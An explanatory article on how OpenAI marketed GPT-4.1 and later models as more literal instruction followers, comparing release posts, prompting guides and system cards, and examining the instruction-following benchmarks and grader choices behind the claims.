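# How GPT-4.1 and Later AI Models Were Marketed as More Literal Instruction Followers

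## What does it mean for a model to follow instructions literally?

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to other text, called a prompt. Most prompts contain instructions, such as "summarise this contract", "reply in French" or "stay under 200 words". Instruction following is how reliably a model's output satisfies the instructions in its prompt. Literal instruction following is the narrower practice of doing what the words of an instruction say, without acting on wishes the writer left unstated or extending the instruction to cases it does not name.

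When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it told software developers in its guide *Using GPT-4.1* that the model follows instructions more literally than its predecessors and that old prompts might need changes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a similar claim about several of its 2026 releases. Whether this change helps a developer depends largely on how much their prompts leave out.

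### How a developer builds on a model

Most people encounter language models in a chat app, but OpenAI at first offered GPT‑4.1 only through its application programming interface (API), according to the company's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*. An API lets one company's software send requests to another's. A bank might use OpenAI's API to build a help desk, or a publisher might use it to sort manuscripts. The developer's program sends a request containing the name of a model and some text. The model generates an answer, and the program shows it to a user or passes it to other software.

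The text in a request usually comes from a developer and a user who never meet. The developer writes the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before any user message. The user then types a question. In its current guide to text generation, OpenAI compares the developer's text to a function in a programming language, which stays fixed, and the user's text to the function's arguments, which vary. In the guide's example, the developer tells the model to talk like a pirate, and the user asks whether semicolons are optional in JavaScript.

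System prompts for real products are longer. OpenAI published a sample for GPT-4.1, written for the customer service agent of a fictional phone company. It specifies the greeting, forbids topics such as politics and medical advice, requires a message to the user before and after every look-up in the company's records, and sets a format for citations. Consumer apps have system prompts too. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the one in the company's chat app gives Claude the current date and encourages certain formatting habits.

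Since its o1 model, OpenAI has used the name "developer messages" for what it previously called system messages, while Anthropic keeps the older term. Both companies rank the developer's instructions above the user's. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* tells developers to use the system role for rules that should hold even if the user asks for something different.

Once the product is live, answers go straight to users without anyone at the developer's company reading them first. Testing beforehand has limits. A model's output is nondeterministic, meaning that the same prompt can produce different text on different runs, and two versions of one model can also respond differently to the same prompt. OpenAI therefore advises developers to fix their product to one dated version and to build automatic tests that they can repeat whenever they change the prompt or the model. But users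 also ask things that no tester thought of. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with its own training in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay about its published rules for model behaviour, which says that some edge cases show up only at scale and that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent. Developers need a way to predict how a model will apply a rule to requests they will never see.

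### Three answers to one request

Suppose a developer runs a gardening app whose system prompt includes the line "Answer in at most three sentences." A user asks for a list of ten vegetables to sow in March.

One model, here called the unreliable model, replies with an introduction, ten numbered items with a paragraph of advice under each, and an offer of further help. The limit in its prompt had no visible effect.

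A literal model stops at three sentences, even if that means fitting all ten names into one long sentence or running out of room for any sowing depths the user also wanted.

An inferring model gives ten short lines, one sentence each, with no introduction. This breaks the limit as written, but it is a reasonable guess at the intent of the developer, who presumably wanted to prevent rambling and wasn't thinking of lists. Intent inference means guessing what the writer of a prompt wanted beyond the literal wording, and acting on that guess.

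Judged only by sentence count, the unreliable model and the inferring model have both failed, but a second question can tell them apart. If another user asks why tomato leaves turn yellow, the inferring model keeps to three sentences because nothing in the question suggests an exception, while the unreliable model may well exceed the limit again.

A company that advertises "better instruction following" is claiming that its model follows instructions reliably, but it says little about whether a sentence limit applies to lists. Even if the inferring model exceeds the limit when it writes a list, it can be said to have followed the instruction as the developer meant it. "More literal" means that the limit applies to lists too, unless the developer writes an exception. The two claims are easy to confuse, partly because a simple automatic test that counts sentences passes the literal model and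 fails the inferring model, whatever the developer meant.

Which answer is better depends on the reason for the three-sentence limit, which is not in the prompt. If the app reads its answers aloud through a watch, the limit may be strict and the ten-line list may be a mistake. If the developer only disliked wordy prose, the list is what they would have wanted.

The argument for literalness is that it makes a model predictable. A developer who finds lists cut short can trace the problem to a line in the prompt and change it. A wrong guess is harder to trace, because no line in the prompt corresponds to it and the model may guess differently the next time. But nobody can foresee every request, and users of a literal model are left to deal with each gap in the prompt. Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged this tension. When Anthropic presented its constitution for Claude in January 2026,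 a document on the values and conduct it wants from the model, it granted that specific rules can make a model "more predictable, transparent, and testable", but added that they can work badly in unanticipated situations or when followed too rigidly. Anthropic was writing about its own rules, though the same reasoning applies to a developer's. OpenAI wants models to give priority to the "letter and spirit" of higher-ranking instructions. In the gardening app, the letter and the spirit may call for different answers, and the model then has to favour one of them.

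### InstructGPT and the user's intent

Three years before GPT-4.1, OpenAI presented better instruction following as a better grasp of what users want. Its earlier GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word in internet text and did not reliably treat a prompt as a request. In January 2022, OpenAI announced that a retrained version, InstructGPT, was now the default in its API. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) called the new models "much better at following user intentions than GPT‑3".

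*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several model answers to the same prompt, a second model learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI trained the first model further to produce answers that the second one scored highly. The researchers asked the contractors to do their best to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear, so the training relied on guesses about intent from the start.

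The contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They also recorded whether an answer kept to explicit limits in the prompt, such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less", which is close to the gardening app's rule. InstructGPT kept to such limits more often than GPT-3 did, so it followed the wording of instructions better and, in the contractors' judgement, the intent behind them too. But the main measure was overall preference, so a contractor could still reward a ten-line list that broke a limit if it seemed to be what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the contractors had not written the prompts, so their idea of the intent could differ from the user's. The contractors also sometimes disagreed with each other; any two of those who supplied the training data gave the same verdict about 73% of the time.

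By 2025 OpenAI was telling developers that GPT-4.1 followed instructions more closely than its predecessors, which had inferred intent more liberally, and it linked this change to more control.

### Steerability and prompt migration

The industry calls that control steerability, meaning how far and how predictably a developer can change a model's behaviour by changing the prompt. Suppose the gardening developer adds the line "If the user asks for a list, give every item." A steerable model would then give complete lists and keep its other answers to three sentences. With a less steerable model, the new line might have no effect, or it might loosen the three-sentence limit for every answer.

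Literal instruction following can make a model easier to steer, because developers can expect the words they add, and nothing else, to change the output. But a model can be steerable without being literal. OpenAI intends some of its models' defaults, such as tone and style, to shift in response to implicit cues, which requires the model to infer intent. It intends the defaults for truthfulness and objectivity to change only in response to explicit instructions.

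Prompt migration means rewriting prompts that work on one model so that they work on another. Suppose the gardening developer wrote the three-sentence rule for an inferring model, which still produced complete lists. On a literal model, the same prompt produces shorter lists, because the old model had been making an exception that nobody had written down. To migrate the prompt, the developer has to notice that exception and write it down, which is hard when a system prompt has grown to several pages over a year or two.

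Developers cannot always put this work off, because AI companies retire old models. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, it gave users of the earlier GPT-4.5 three months to move before it switched that model off in the API.

Four older OpenAI models come up again and again in comparisons with GPT-4.1:

- GPT-4o was a general-purpose model that OpenAI offered both in ChatGPT and through the API, and it is the one against which the company chiefly measured GPT-4.1.
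- GPT-4.5 was a large model, costly to run, that OpenAI had released as a research preview.
- o1 was a reasoning model, which means that it writes out hidden working before it answers.
- o3-mini was a smaller reasoning model.

GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so a comparison with o1 or o3-mini sets it against models that do extra work before each answer.

### Release posts, prompting guides and system cards

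AI companies describe their models in several kinds of document, and the kind matters when weighing a claim. A release post is the public announcement of a new model on the company's website. The company writes it to sell the model to customers, and journalists also read it for news. OpenAI's post for GPT-4.1 is typical, consisting mostly of benchmark scores (results on standard tests), favourable reports from six business customers, including Thomson Reuters and the investment firm Carlyle, and a table of prices. OpenAI mentions literalness in one sentence, well down the page, as something early testers had noticed.

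A prompting guide gives technical advice on writing prompts for a particular model to developers who have already chosen it or are thinking of switching to it. OpenAI also uses its GPT-4.1 guide to promote the model, calling its instruction following "outstanding". But the company has a reason to mention faults and remedies too, because it wants its customers' products to work, and the same guide lists common failures and repeatedly advises developers to test every change. A warning that customers may have to rewrite prompts that already work is somewhat more believable than the praise around it because it is awkward for a seller to give, though it is still the company's own account of its product.

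A system card, or model card, is a company's report on a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. Its readers include safety researchers, government officials and corporate buyers who want to know what could go wrong. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) names system cards as a place where the company will be open about how Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended. Because the purpose is disclosure, readers can expect a system card to include failures that a release post would leave out. But the company that built the model writes the card and chooses which tests to report.

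## What did OpenAI say about GPT-4.1 at launch?

OpenAI announced GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, along with two smaller and cheaper versions, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. At the top of its release post, OpenAI told developers that the new models beat GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini "across the board" and brought "major gains in coding and instruction following". It also promoted their ability to handle very long documents. "Across the board" was slightly too strong, since GPT-4o scored a point higher than GPT-4.1 on one test in the post's own results table.

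### A single line about literalness

OpenAI opens the post's section on instruction following with the claim that GPT-4.1 "follows instructions more reliably", and lists the kinds of instruction that developers had said they cared about. For example, a developer might specify an output format, tell the model never to send users to the support desk, or ask it to admit when it doesn't know something. The developer states each of these wishes explicitly, so OpenAI's claim here is about reliability rather than literalness.

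OpenAI then gives several benchmark results, and after the last one it says that "Early testers noted that GPT‑4.1 can be more literal". It recommends "being explicit and specific in prompts" and links to the prompting guide. OpenAI doesn't say how often the model is more literal, give an example of what the testers saw, or indicate whether they liked it. Just before mentioning literalness, OpenAI says that better instruction following "makes existing applications more reliable", and customer testimonials start soon after.

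In *GPT-4.1*, a summary published on his software blog on launch day, Willison (2025) described the claimed improvements as better adherence to requested formats and to negative instructions, which tell a model what to avoid. His summary fairly reflected what OpenAI's post emphasised.

### What developers read in the prompting guide

OpenAI was firmer in the linked *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (2025), whose second paragraph presented literalness as a result of training.

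| | Release post | Prompting guide |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | GPT-4.1 "can be more literal" | The model "is trained to follow instructions more closely and more literally" than earlier ones |
| Basis for the claim | Early testers noticed it | OpenAI's training of the model |
| Position | After the instruction-following benchmarks | Second paragraph |
| Advice | Be explicit and specific | Expect some prompt migration |

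In the guide, OpenAI also explained that earlier models "tended to more liberally infer intent" from prompts. Developers could learn from this that their existing prompts might depend on guesses that GPT-4.1 no longer made as freely. On this point, the release post offered customers only the standard advice to write clear prompts.

OpenAI promised more reliable applications in the post, but later in the guide it warned that "existing prompts optimized for other models may not immediately work with this model". Both can be true, because stricter use of a rule such as the gardening app's three-sentence limit helps only developers who wanted the rule to apply everywhere.

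"Trained to" is also ambiguous. OpenAI may have set out to make the model more literal, or the literalness may have been a side effect of training for reliability. In the post, OpenAI mentions training GPT-4.1 to follow formats for code edits, to pick out details from earlier in a conversation and to attend to relevant text throughout long inputs. OpenAI doesn't describe any training aimed at inferring intent in either document. The early testers' accounts don't settle the question, because they could have noticed either an intended change or a side effect.

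OpenAI disclosed the drawback near the top of the guide, which it linked to from the post. It also offered reassurance that one firm sentence of clarification is "almost always sufficient" to correct unexpected behavior, but gave no figures to support this. Its *Prompt Migration Guide*, a separate notebook on adapting old prompts, is blunter and warns that GPT-4.1 can take unclear instructions literally, with "unexpected or incorrect results".

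OpenAI has since given the point more prominence. The current version of its GPT-4.1 guide includes an added list of what is new in the model, and the first item is "closer and more literal instruction following."

### Did Blue J and Hex measure instruction following?

OpenAI ended the instruction-following section of its release post with results from two customers that had tested the model early: Blue J, which sells tax research software, and Hex, which makes data analysis tools.

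Blue J found GPT-4.1 53% more accurate than GPT-4o on an internal benchmark of its most challenging real-world tax scenarios. The figure is presumably relative, because OpenAI marks percentage-point gains elsewhere in the post with "abs" but doesn't here. It could mean a rise from 20% correct to about 31%, or from 60% to about 92%. OpenAI doesn't give either model's score or the number of scenarios.

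The company credits the gain partly to better comprehension of complex regulations and partly to the model's ability to follow "nuanced instructions over long contexts". Accuracy on tax questions cannot separate the two, because a model can follow every instruction in its prompt and still misread the tax code, or answer correctly but ignore the format the developer asked for. More recent knowledge may also have helped. Willison noted that GPT-4.1's knowledge ran to the end of May 2024, while OpenAI's previous models mostly stopped at September 2023. How much that mattered depends on how much of the law Blue J supplied in its prompts, which OpenAI does not mention. To isolate instruction following, Blue J would have had to grade compliance with the prompt separately from the tax answer.

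Hex reported a nearly twofold improvement on its hardest set of tasks in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. OpenAI called this a gain in "instruction following and semantic understanding", but its explanation was mostly about semantic understanding. It said GPT-4.1 was more reliable at choosing the correct tables from large databases with an ambiguous structure. For example, an analyst might ask for last month's revenue when the database has separate tables for orders, invoices and payments. Reading the request literally isn't enough to choose a table, so the model has to infer what the analyst means by revenue.

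OpenAI adds that this choice of tables is "difficult to tune through prompting alone", so developers could not easily have gotten the same improvement by writing better instructions. If anything, Hex's result suggests that GPT-4.1 had become better at working out what people meant, at least in this setting. A model can follow the rules in its prompt more literally and still be good at filling in what a vague question leaves out.

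The evidence closest to literalness is in the coding section of the post. OpenAI reports that in its internal tests, extraneous edits, meaning code changes the task did not call for, fell from 9% with GPT-4o to 2% with GPT-4.1. Windsurf, which makes a code editor, said its users found the new model about half as likely to repeat unnecessary edits. Making only the requested changes fits the definition of literal instruction following fairly well, although an extraneous edit can also be a plain mistake.

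All these results come from OpenAI or from customers that OpenAI chose to feature. Blue J and Hex reported only on their hardest cases, so readers can't tell whether GPT-4.1 did better, worse or about the same on their everyday work.

### API-only release, prices and the end of GPT-4.5

OpenAI at first sold GPT-4.1 only through its API. Microsoft announced in *Announcing the GPT-4.1 model series for Azure AI Foundry and GitHub developers* (2025) that it was offering the model to customers of its cloud and of GitHub, its code-sharing platform. OpenAI told ChatGPT users that it had been adding many of the same improvements, including those in instruction following, to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o.

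OpenAI priced GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. OpenAI said the median query cost 26% less than on GPT-4o. It also raised its discount on repeated input from 50% to 75%, which makes long system prompts cheaper because an app sends the same one with every request. A 2,000-token system prompt costs 0.4 cents per request at full price and 0.1 cents with the discount. Developers who had to spell out more for a literal model would therefore pay little for the extra text, and most of the added burden would be the time spent writing and testing it.

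On the day it launched GPT-4.1, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4.5 Preview in the API on 14 July 2025. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of model retirements, lists GPT-4.1 as the recommended replacement. OpenAI said it was withdrawing GPT-4.5 Preview because GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities" at lower cost and with faster responses.

The "major gains" in instruction following were over GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 matched or beat GPT-4.1 on every instruction-following test in the release post. OpenAI promised to carry the creativity, writing quality, humour and nuance that customers liked in GPT-4.5 into future API models, which suggests it did not think GPT-4.1 had fully matched GPT-4.5 in these qualities.

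### A launch without a system card

OpenAI published no system card with GPT-4.1 and did not discuss safety testing in the release post. Two days after the launch, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had released the model without a safety report, "saying that it was not a frontier model". In the industry, "frontier" usually refers to the most capable current models, but there is no agreed threshold.

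There is a case for OpenAI's position, since a model that adds little to what a company has already tested and released is unlikely to bring a new catastrophic danger. In February, OpenAI (2025) had published a system card for GPT-4.5, then its largest model, and found no significant increase in safety risk over existing models. GPT-4.1 also scored clearly below o1 and o3-mini on the tests of science and competition mathematics in the release post.

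But OpenAI also marketed GPT-4.1 as "a leading model for coding", and it beat GPT-4.5, o1 and o3-mini on the post's main software engineering test. A system card can also cover more than catastrophic danger. Buyers of a model that follows instructions more closely might reasonably ask how it handles harmful instructions or a user's attempt to override the developer's rules, and whether the model counts as "frontier" has little bearing on either question.

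Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, criticised OpenAI and other companies for using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful new models, according to Goldman and Kahn's summary of her view. She saw an emerging pattern of launches with late or missing documentation, and concluded that "voluntary commitments only go so far".

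The timing added to the criticism. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for catastrophic risks, the day after it launched GPT-4.1. The Financial Times had recently reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* discussed the missing report alongside the Financial Times story. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and disputed descriptions of reduced testing as unfair.

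OpenAI did not publish a system card for GPT-4.1, though it did publish one for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models released the same week. In that card, OpenAI said that neither model had reached the "High" threshold in any of the framework's risk categories.

OpenAI published the first results on 14 May 2025, a month after developers could start building on GPT-4.1. It wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini had gone through "standard safety evaluations" and that detailed results were on its new Safety Evaluations Hub, a website where buyers could compare test scores for several models. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reported that OpenAI described the hub as holding only "a subset" of its results.

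### From ChatGPT to a shutdown date

OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT on the same day, citing "popular demand". Plus, Pro and Team subscribers could pick it from a menu of additional models. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, wrote on X, "We built it for developers", according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*.

OpenAI told ChatGPT users that GPT-4.1 was "even stronger at precise instruction following" than GPT-4o, but did not repeat the warning about literal readings. The omission probably did less harm than it would have in the API, since chat users see the answer and can rephrase the question. GPT-4.1 mini reached more people, because OpenAI switched free users to it once they had used up their GPT-4o allowance. Those users had not chosen it and had little reason to look for a prompting guide.

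GPT-4.1's role in the API narrowed to that of a fast model for work that needs no hidden reasoning. By spring 2026, OpenAI described it in *GPT-4.1*, the model's developer documentation page, as its "smartest non-reasoning model" and wrote that it "excels at instruction following and tool calling". The price had not changed, but OpenAI advised developers to start with the newer GPT-5 for complex tasks. OpenAI did not mention literalness on the page, so developers choosing a model there still had to open the guide to learn about it.

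OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.1 in stages. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4o and others, but that the API would not change for the time being. Most of the announcement was about GPT-4o, which had devoted users, and OpenAI gave no separate reason for removing GPT-4.1.

The API retirements began with GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI scheduled to shut down on 23 October 2026 along with many other older models. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about the shutdowns, one user objected to losing customised models that "many of us spent disproportionate amounts of time tweaking to our needs".

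OpenAI then gave notice on 14 October 2026 that it plans to shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini in the API on 14 January 2027, along with any versions that customers have trained further on their own data. It recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement, as it does for GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the original GPT-5 models.

Three months' notice seems shorter than OpenAI's own policy allows. On the same page, the company promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, and it gave users of GPT-5 and o3 the full six. It doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 got less. On 4 December, Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) still listed the January date. Developers who still use prompts they rewrote for GPT-4.1 in 2025 have until then to get them working on another model.

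## Which benchmarks did the GPT-4.1 claims rest on?

OpenAI supported its claim of major gains in instruction following with scores from five tests. Four are public tests built by outside researchers (IFEval, Multi-IF, COLLIE and MultiChallenge), and the fifth is OpenAI's own. GPT-4.1 scored higher than GPT-4o on all five. But the tests mostly measure how many clear instructions a model obeys, so the scores are evidence that GPT-4.1 is more reliable but provide little evidence about whether it is more literal.

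### Tests that a program can score

IFEval contains only instructions that a short computer program can verify, so scoring doesn't depend on judgments such as whether an answer is funny enough. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes 25 kinds of instruction, including word limits, banned words, a set number of bullet points and answers without commas. It presents 541 prompts, each with at least one such instruction. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests the name, place and year, and sets a limit of fewer than 487 words. The sample answer (John Gamgee, London, 1876) passes because it is only about ten words long. The program checks only the word count, so an answer of that length naming the wrong inventor would also pass.

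Zhou and colleagues scored answers in two ways. Under the strict rule, an answer has to pass exactly as the model wrote it. The loose rule also accepts an answer that passes once the program removes bold type or the first or last line, so an opening like "Sure, here it is:" doesn't cause an otherwise correct answer to fail. Researchers can apply either rule to single instructions or to whole prompts, where one missed instruction fails the prompt. GPT-4's four scores ranged from 76.9% to 85.4% in 2023.

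OpenAI reported a score of 87.4% for GPT-4.1 without saying which of the four scoring rules it used. It presumably scored GPT-4o the same way, so the 6.4-point gap between the two models should be a fair comparison. But GPT-4's score varied by more than that depending on the scoring rule, so a buyer can't safely compare OpenAI's figure with another company's.

*Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024), from a team at Meta, extends IFEval to conversations. The team started with IFEval prompts and had a language model write two further user messages, each adding an instruction of a randomly chosen type. They then translated many of the resulting conversations, bringing the total to 4,501 in eight languages. In one, a user asks for an advertisement for a divorce lawyer, then adds demands about length, exact phrases and keywords. The instructions accumulate, so a model that meets a new word limit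 but drops an earlier keyword loses marks.

The Multi-IF score is an average of strict and loose accuracy, each counted per instruction and per conversation. All 14 models that He and colleagues tested got worse with each turn. GPT-4o fell from 84.3% on the first turn to 63.1% on the third. OpenAI reported 60.9% for a later version of GPT-4o, but did not explain whether this was a third-turn score or an average over all three turns. Because Multi-IF reuses IFEval's prompts and types of instruction, good results on both are weaker evidence than good results on two unrelated tests.

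*COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is more like a set of word puzzles, with 2,080 of them built from 13 patterns. One requires a sentence of exactly 82 characters, counting spaces. Another requires a ten-word sentence whose third, seventh and tenth words are "soft", "beach" and "math". The researchers took the required numbers and words from text in Wikipedia, news articles and old books, so every puzzle has at least one natural solution. A program marks each answer true or false, and a clumsy sentence passes if it meets the requirements.

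In July 2023, GPT-4 solved 50.9% of the COLLIE puzzles. It could always begin a sentence with a given word, but it ended one with a given word only 40% to 60% of the time. Ending with a given word requires a model to plan ahead as it writes. A reasoning model can draft and count in hidden reasoning before it answers, which probably explains why o3-mini scored 98.7% in OpenAI's tests and GPT-4.1 only 65.8%. An instruction like "exactly 82 characters" is hard to misread, so GPT-4.1 more likely failed here because it counted or planned badly than because it disregarded the instructions.

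### MultiChallenge and the nut allergy

OpenAI featured the MultiChallenge benchmark at the top of its release post, calling it "a measure of instruction following ability". *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a team at the data company Scale AI, described it more broadly, as a test of instruction following, attention to context and reasoning together. The benchmark has 273 conversations, averaging five turns and about 1,200 words. Each ends with a user message for the model to answer.

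| Category | Conversations | Sample conversation | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 69 | The organiser of a children's film festival rules out films with UK age ratings of 15 or 18, and later asks for historical films | Keep to the age limit |
| Inference memory | 113 | A user looking for a restaurant mentions their girlfriend's nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her | Leave out nuts |
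| Versioned editing | 41 | A user revises a schedule several times, then refers back to an earlier version | Edit the right version |
| Self-coherence | 50 | The model has explained that an e-reader needs registering after it connects to wifi, but the user assumes that the only step left is choosing a book | Mention the registration |

A language model grades these answers because no simple program can. It reads only the final reply and answers a yes/no question that a human writer attached to the conversation. For the desserts, the question is whether any of the recipes contains nuts. (Sirdeshmukh and colleagues define "yes" as a pass, which can't be right for this question as they printed it.) The overall score is the average of the four category scores.

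Instruction retention fits OpenAI's description well, but it accounts for only a quarter of the conversations in MultiChallenge. Self-coherence mostly tests whether a model will contradict a user who has made a mistake. Inference memory, the largest category, rewards models for inferring what the user wants. In the example of a user who mentioned a nut allergy earlier, the last message deliberately leaves the allergy out, so a model that acted on that message alone might suggest almond biscuits. GPT-4.1's gain on MultiChallenge could therefore come partly from getting better at noticing unstated wishes, which is nearly the opposite of becoming more literal. OpenAI gave no scores by category that would settle this.

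Some of GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4o may come from how Scale AI selected the conversations. A simulated user tried to make one of six leading models fail, human editors reworked the results, and the team kept a conversation only if at least three of the six failed it. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was one of the six and scored lowest, at 12.5% in human grading. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is biased against these models. OpenAI's baseline was the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which probably shared some of the August version's weaknesses, but it is hard to estimate how much this contributed to GPT-4.1's lead.

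### OpenAI's internal test

OpenAI based its own test on feedback from developers and on the ways they use its API. It described six categories:

- **Format:** answer in a specified format, such as XML or Markdown.
- **Negative instructions:** avoid something, such as telling users to contact support.
- **Ordered instructions:** ask for the user's name, then for their email address.
- **Content requirements:** include the amount of protein in any nutrition plan.
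- **Ranking:** sort the answer by population.
- **Overconfidence:** give the support team's email address if the model doesn't know the answer.

These resemble a real system prompt much more than an 82-character sentence does. The test has easy, medium and hard prompts, but OpenAI's results table covers only the hard ones, where GPT-4.1 scored 49.1% and GPT-4o 29.2%. OpenAI did not disclose how many prompts the test has, who or what graded the answers, or whether an answer fails if it misses one instruction but follows all the others.

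The 19.9-point gain is the largest in the table. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in the family, also beat GPT-4o on this internal test, though it lost to GPT-4o on all the public ones. Perhaps the internal test captures what API customers need, which OpenAI says it had in mind when it trained these models. Or the training may have resembled the test, which OpenAI built to track its models' performance. A company that watches a score throughout development will tend to improve it. Outsiders can't check either explanation without the prompts.

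### GPT-4.1 against four other models

OpenAI's table for instruction following has six rows, because it scored MultiChallenge with two different graders. All figures are percentages.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test (hard) | 49.1 | 29.2 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 50.0 |
| MultiChallenge (GPT-4o as grader) | 38.3 | 27.8 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 39.9 |
| MultiChallenge (o3-mini as grader) | 46.2 | 39.9 | 50.1 | 52.9 | 50.2 |
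| COLLIE | 65.8 | 50.2 | 72.3 | 95.3 | 98.7 |
| IFEval | 87.4 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 93.9 |
| Multi-IF | 70.8 | 60.9 | 70.8 | 77.9 | 79.5 |

GPT-4.1 scores higher than GPT-4o in all six rows, by between 6.3 and 19.9 points. It scores lower than GPT-4.5 in five rows and ties with it on Multi-IF. Both reasoning models score higher than GPT-4.1 in every row, although o3-mini leads by less than a point on the internal test. OpenAI could have used the same figures to present GPT-4.1 as a slightly weaker instruction follower than three models it already sold.

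GPT-4o was still a fair baseline for many customers because, like GPT-4.1, it answers without hidden reasoning. A developer who needs quick, affordable replies may not care that o1 is better at counting characters. For that developer, GPT-4.1 mini looks even better, since it beat GPT-4o on all six rows at a fifth of GPT-4.1's price.

OpenAI was moving GPT-4.5 customers to GPT-4.1, which scored lower than GPT-4.5 by 4.9 points on OpenAI's internal test, 5.5 on MultiChallenge with its usual grader and 6.5 on COLLIE. These losses are modest, but a GPT-4.5 customer who read only the top of the post would have expected a gain.

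### How a different grader shrank the headline gain

OpenAI published two MultiChallenge scores for each model because it doubted the benchmark's default grader, GPT-4o. In a footnote, the company wrote that GPT-4o "frequently mis-scores model responses" and that o3-mini was significantly more accurate on the samples its staff had inspected. It did not give the number of samples.

GPT-4.1 leads GPT-4o by 10.5 points (38.3% against 27.8%) when GPT-4o, the default grader, scores the responses, but by only 6.3 points (46.2% against 39.9%) when o3-mini does. Relative to GPT-4o's score, the gain shrinks from 38% to 16%. Both models score higher under o3-mini, but GPT-4o rises by 12.1 points and GPT-4.1 by 7.9. If o3-mini's grades are more accurate, the default grader underrated GPT-4o by more than GPT-4.1 and so exaggerated the improvement.

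Changing the grader also reverses some rankings. GPT-4.1 nano trails GPT-4o mini by 5.3 points with the default grader but leads it by 5.5 when o3-mini is the grader. The same change moves o3-mini from 3.9 points behind GPT-4.5 to 0.1 points ahead, though o3-mini was then grading its own answers.

OpenAI's footnote seems to conflict with Sirdeshmukh and colleagues' report that GPT-4o's grades agreed with those of human raters about 94% of the time. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the human raters passed the six models on only about 23% of the conversations, and a grader that failed every answer would have agreed with them about 77% of the time. The study also measured agreement on answers from 2024 models, and the grader may have been less accurate on answers from newer ones. Even a 6% error rate is a concern when the differences between models are 6 or 10 points.

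OpenAI put the 10.5-point gain at the top of its post and repeated it in the section on instruction following. Readers had to subtract two numbers in the appendix to find the 6.3-point gain. OpenAI said it published both sets of results for consistency with the benchmark's public leaderboard, and it would also have been criticized for quoting only results from a grader it chose itself. But the gain it featured came from the grader it considered less accurate.

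### When GPT-4.1 plays the customer

Another footnote concerns τ-bench, a test that OpenAI listed under function calling (the use of software tools). In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a model acts as a customer service agent for a shop or an airline. The agent receives a policy document and tools that can read and change the company's records. A second model plays the customer, following a script that the agent can't see.

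In one retail task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if the shop's final records show the return and no other change, and if the agent's messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

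GPT-4.1 passed 68.0% of the retail tasks when GPT-4o simulated the customer, and 73.6% when GPT-4.1 did. OpenAI says GPT-4.1 simulates the customer better because it follows instructions better. This is plausible, since a simulated customer that leaves out part of its request can make even a perfect agent fail. OpenAI concluded that the higher figure represents "the true performance of the evaluated model".

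GPT-4.1 scored slightly below o1 (70.8%) and GPT-4.5 (68.4%) when all three were tested with GPT-4o as the customer. Its higher figure exceeds both scores but isn't directly comparable with them, because it came from tests with the new customer. OpenAI published those results only for the three GPT-4.1 models.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the choice of customer model affects scores. With GPT-4o as the agent, retail scores ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% across four customer models. The researchers also recruited people to play the customer in 18 of the tasks, chosen so that the agent would succeed with simulated customers half the time on average. With participants from the United States, it succeeded 45.2% of the time. On some tasks the differences were larger, in both directions. Where the agent had never succeeded with simulated customers,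 its success rate with people was 30.8%, and where it had succeeded 60% of the time, its rate with people was 39.0%. A customer model that follows its script closely may make τ-bench a cleaner test of the agent, but not necessarily a better guide to how the agent will do with real customers.

The harness can affect the score even more than the simulated customer does. On the airline tasks, OpenAI reported 49.4% for GPT-4.1, while *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists 16.0% with a general-purpose harness.

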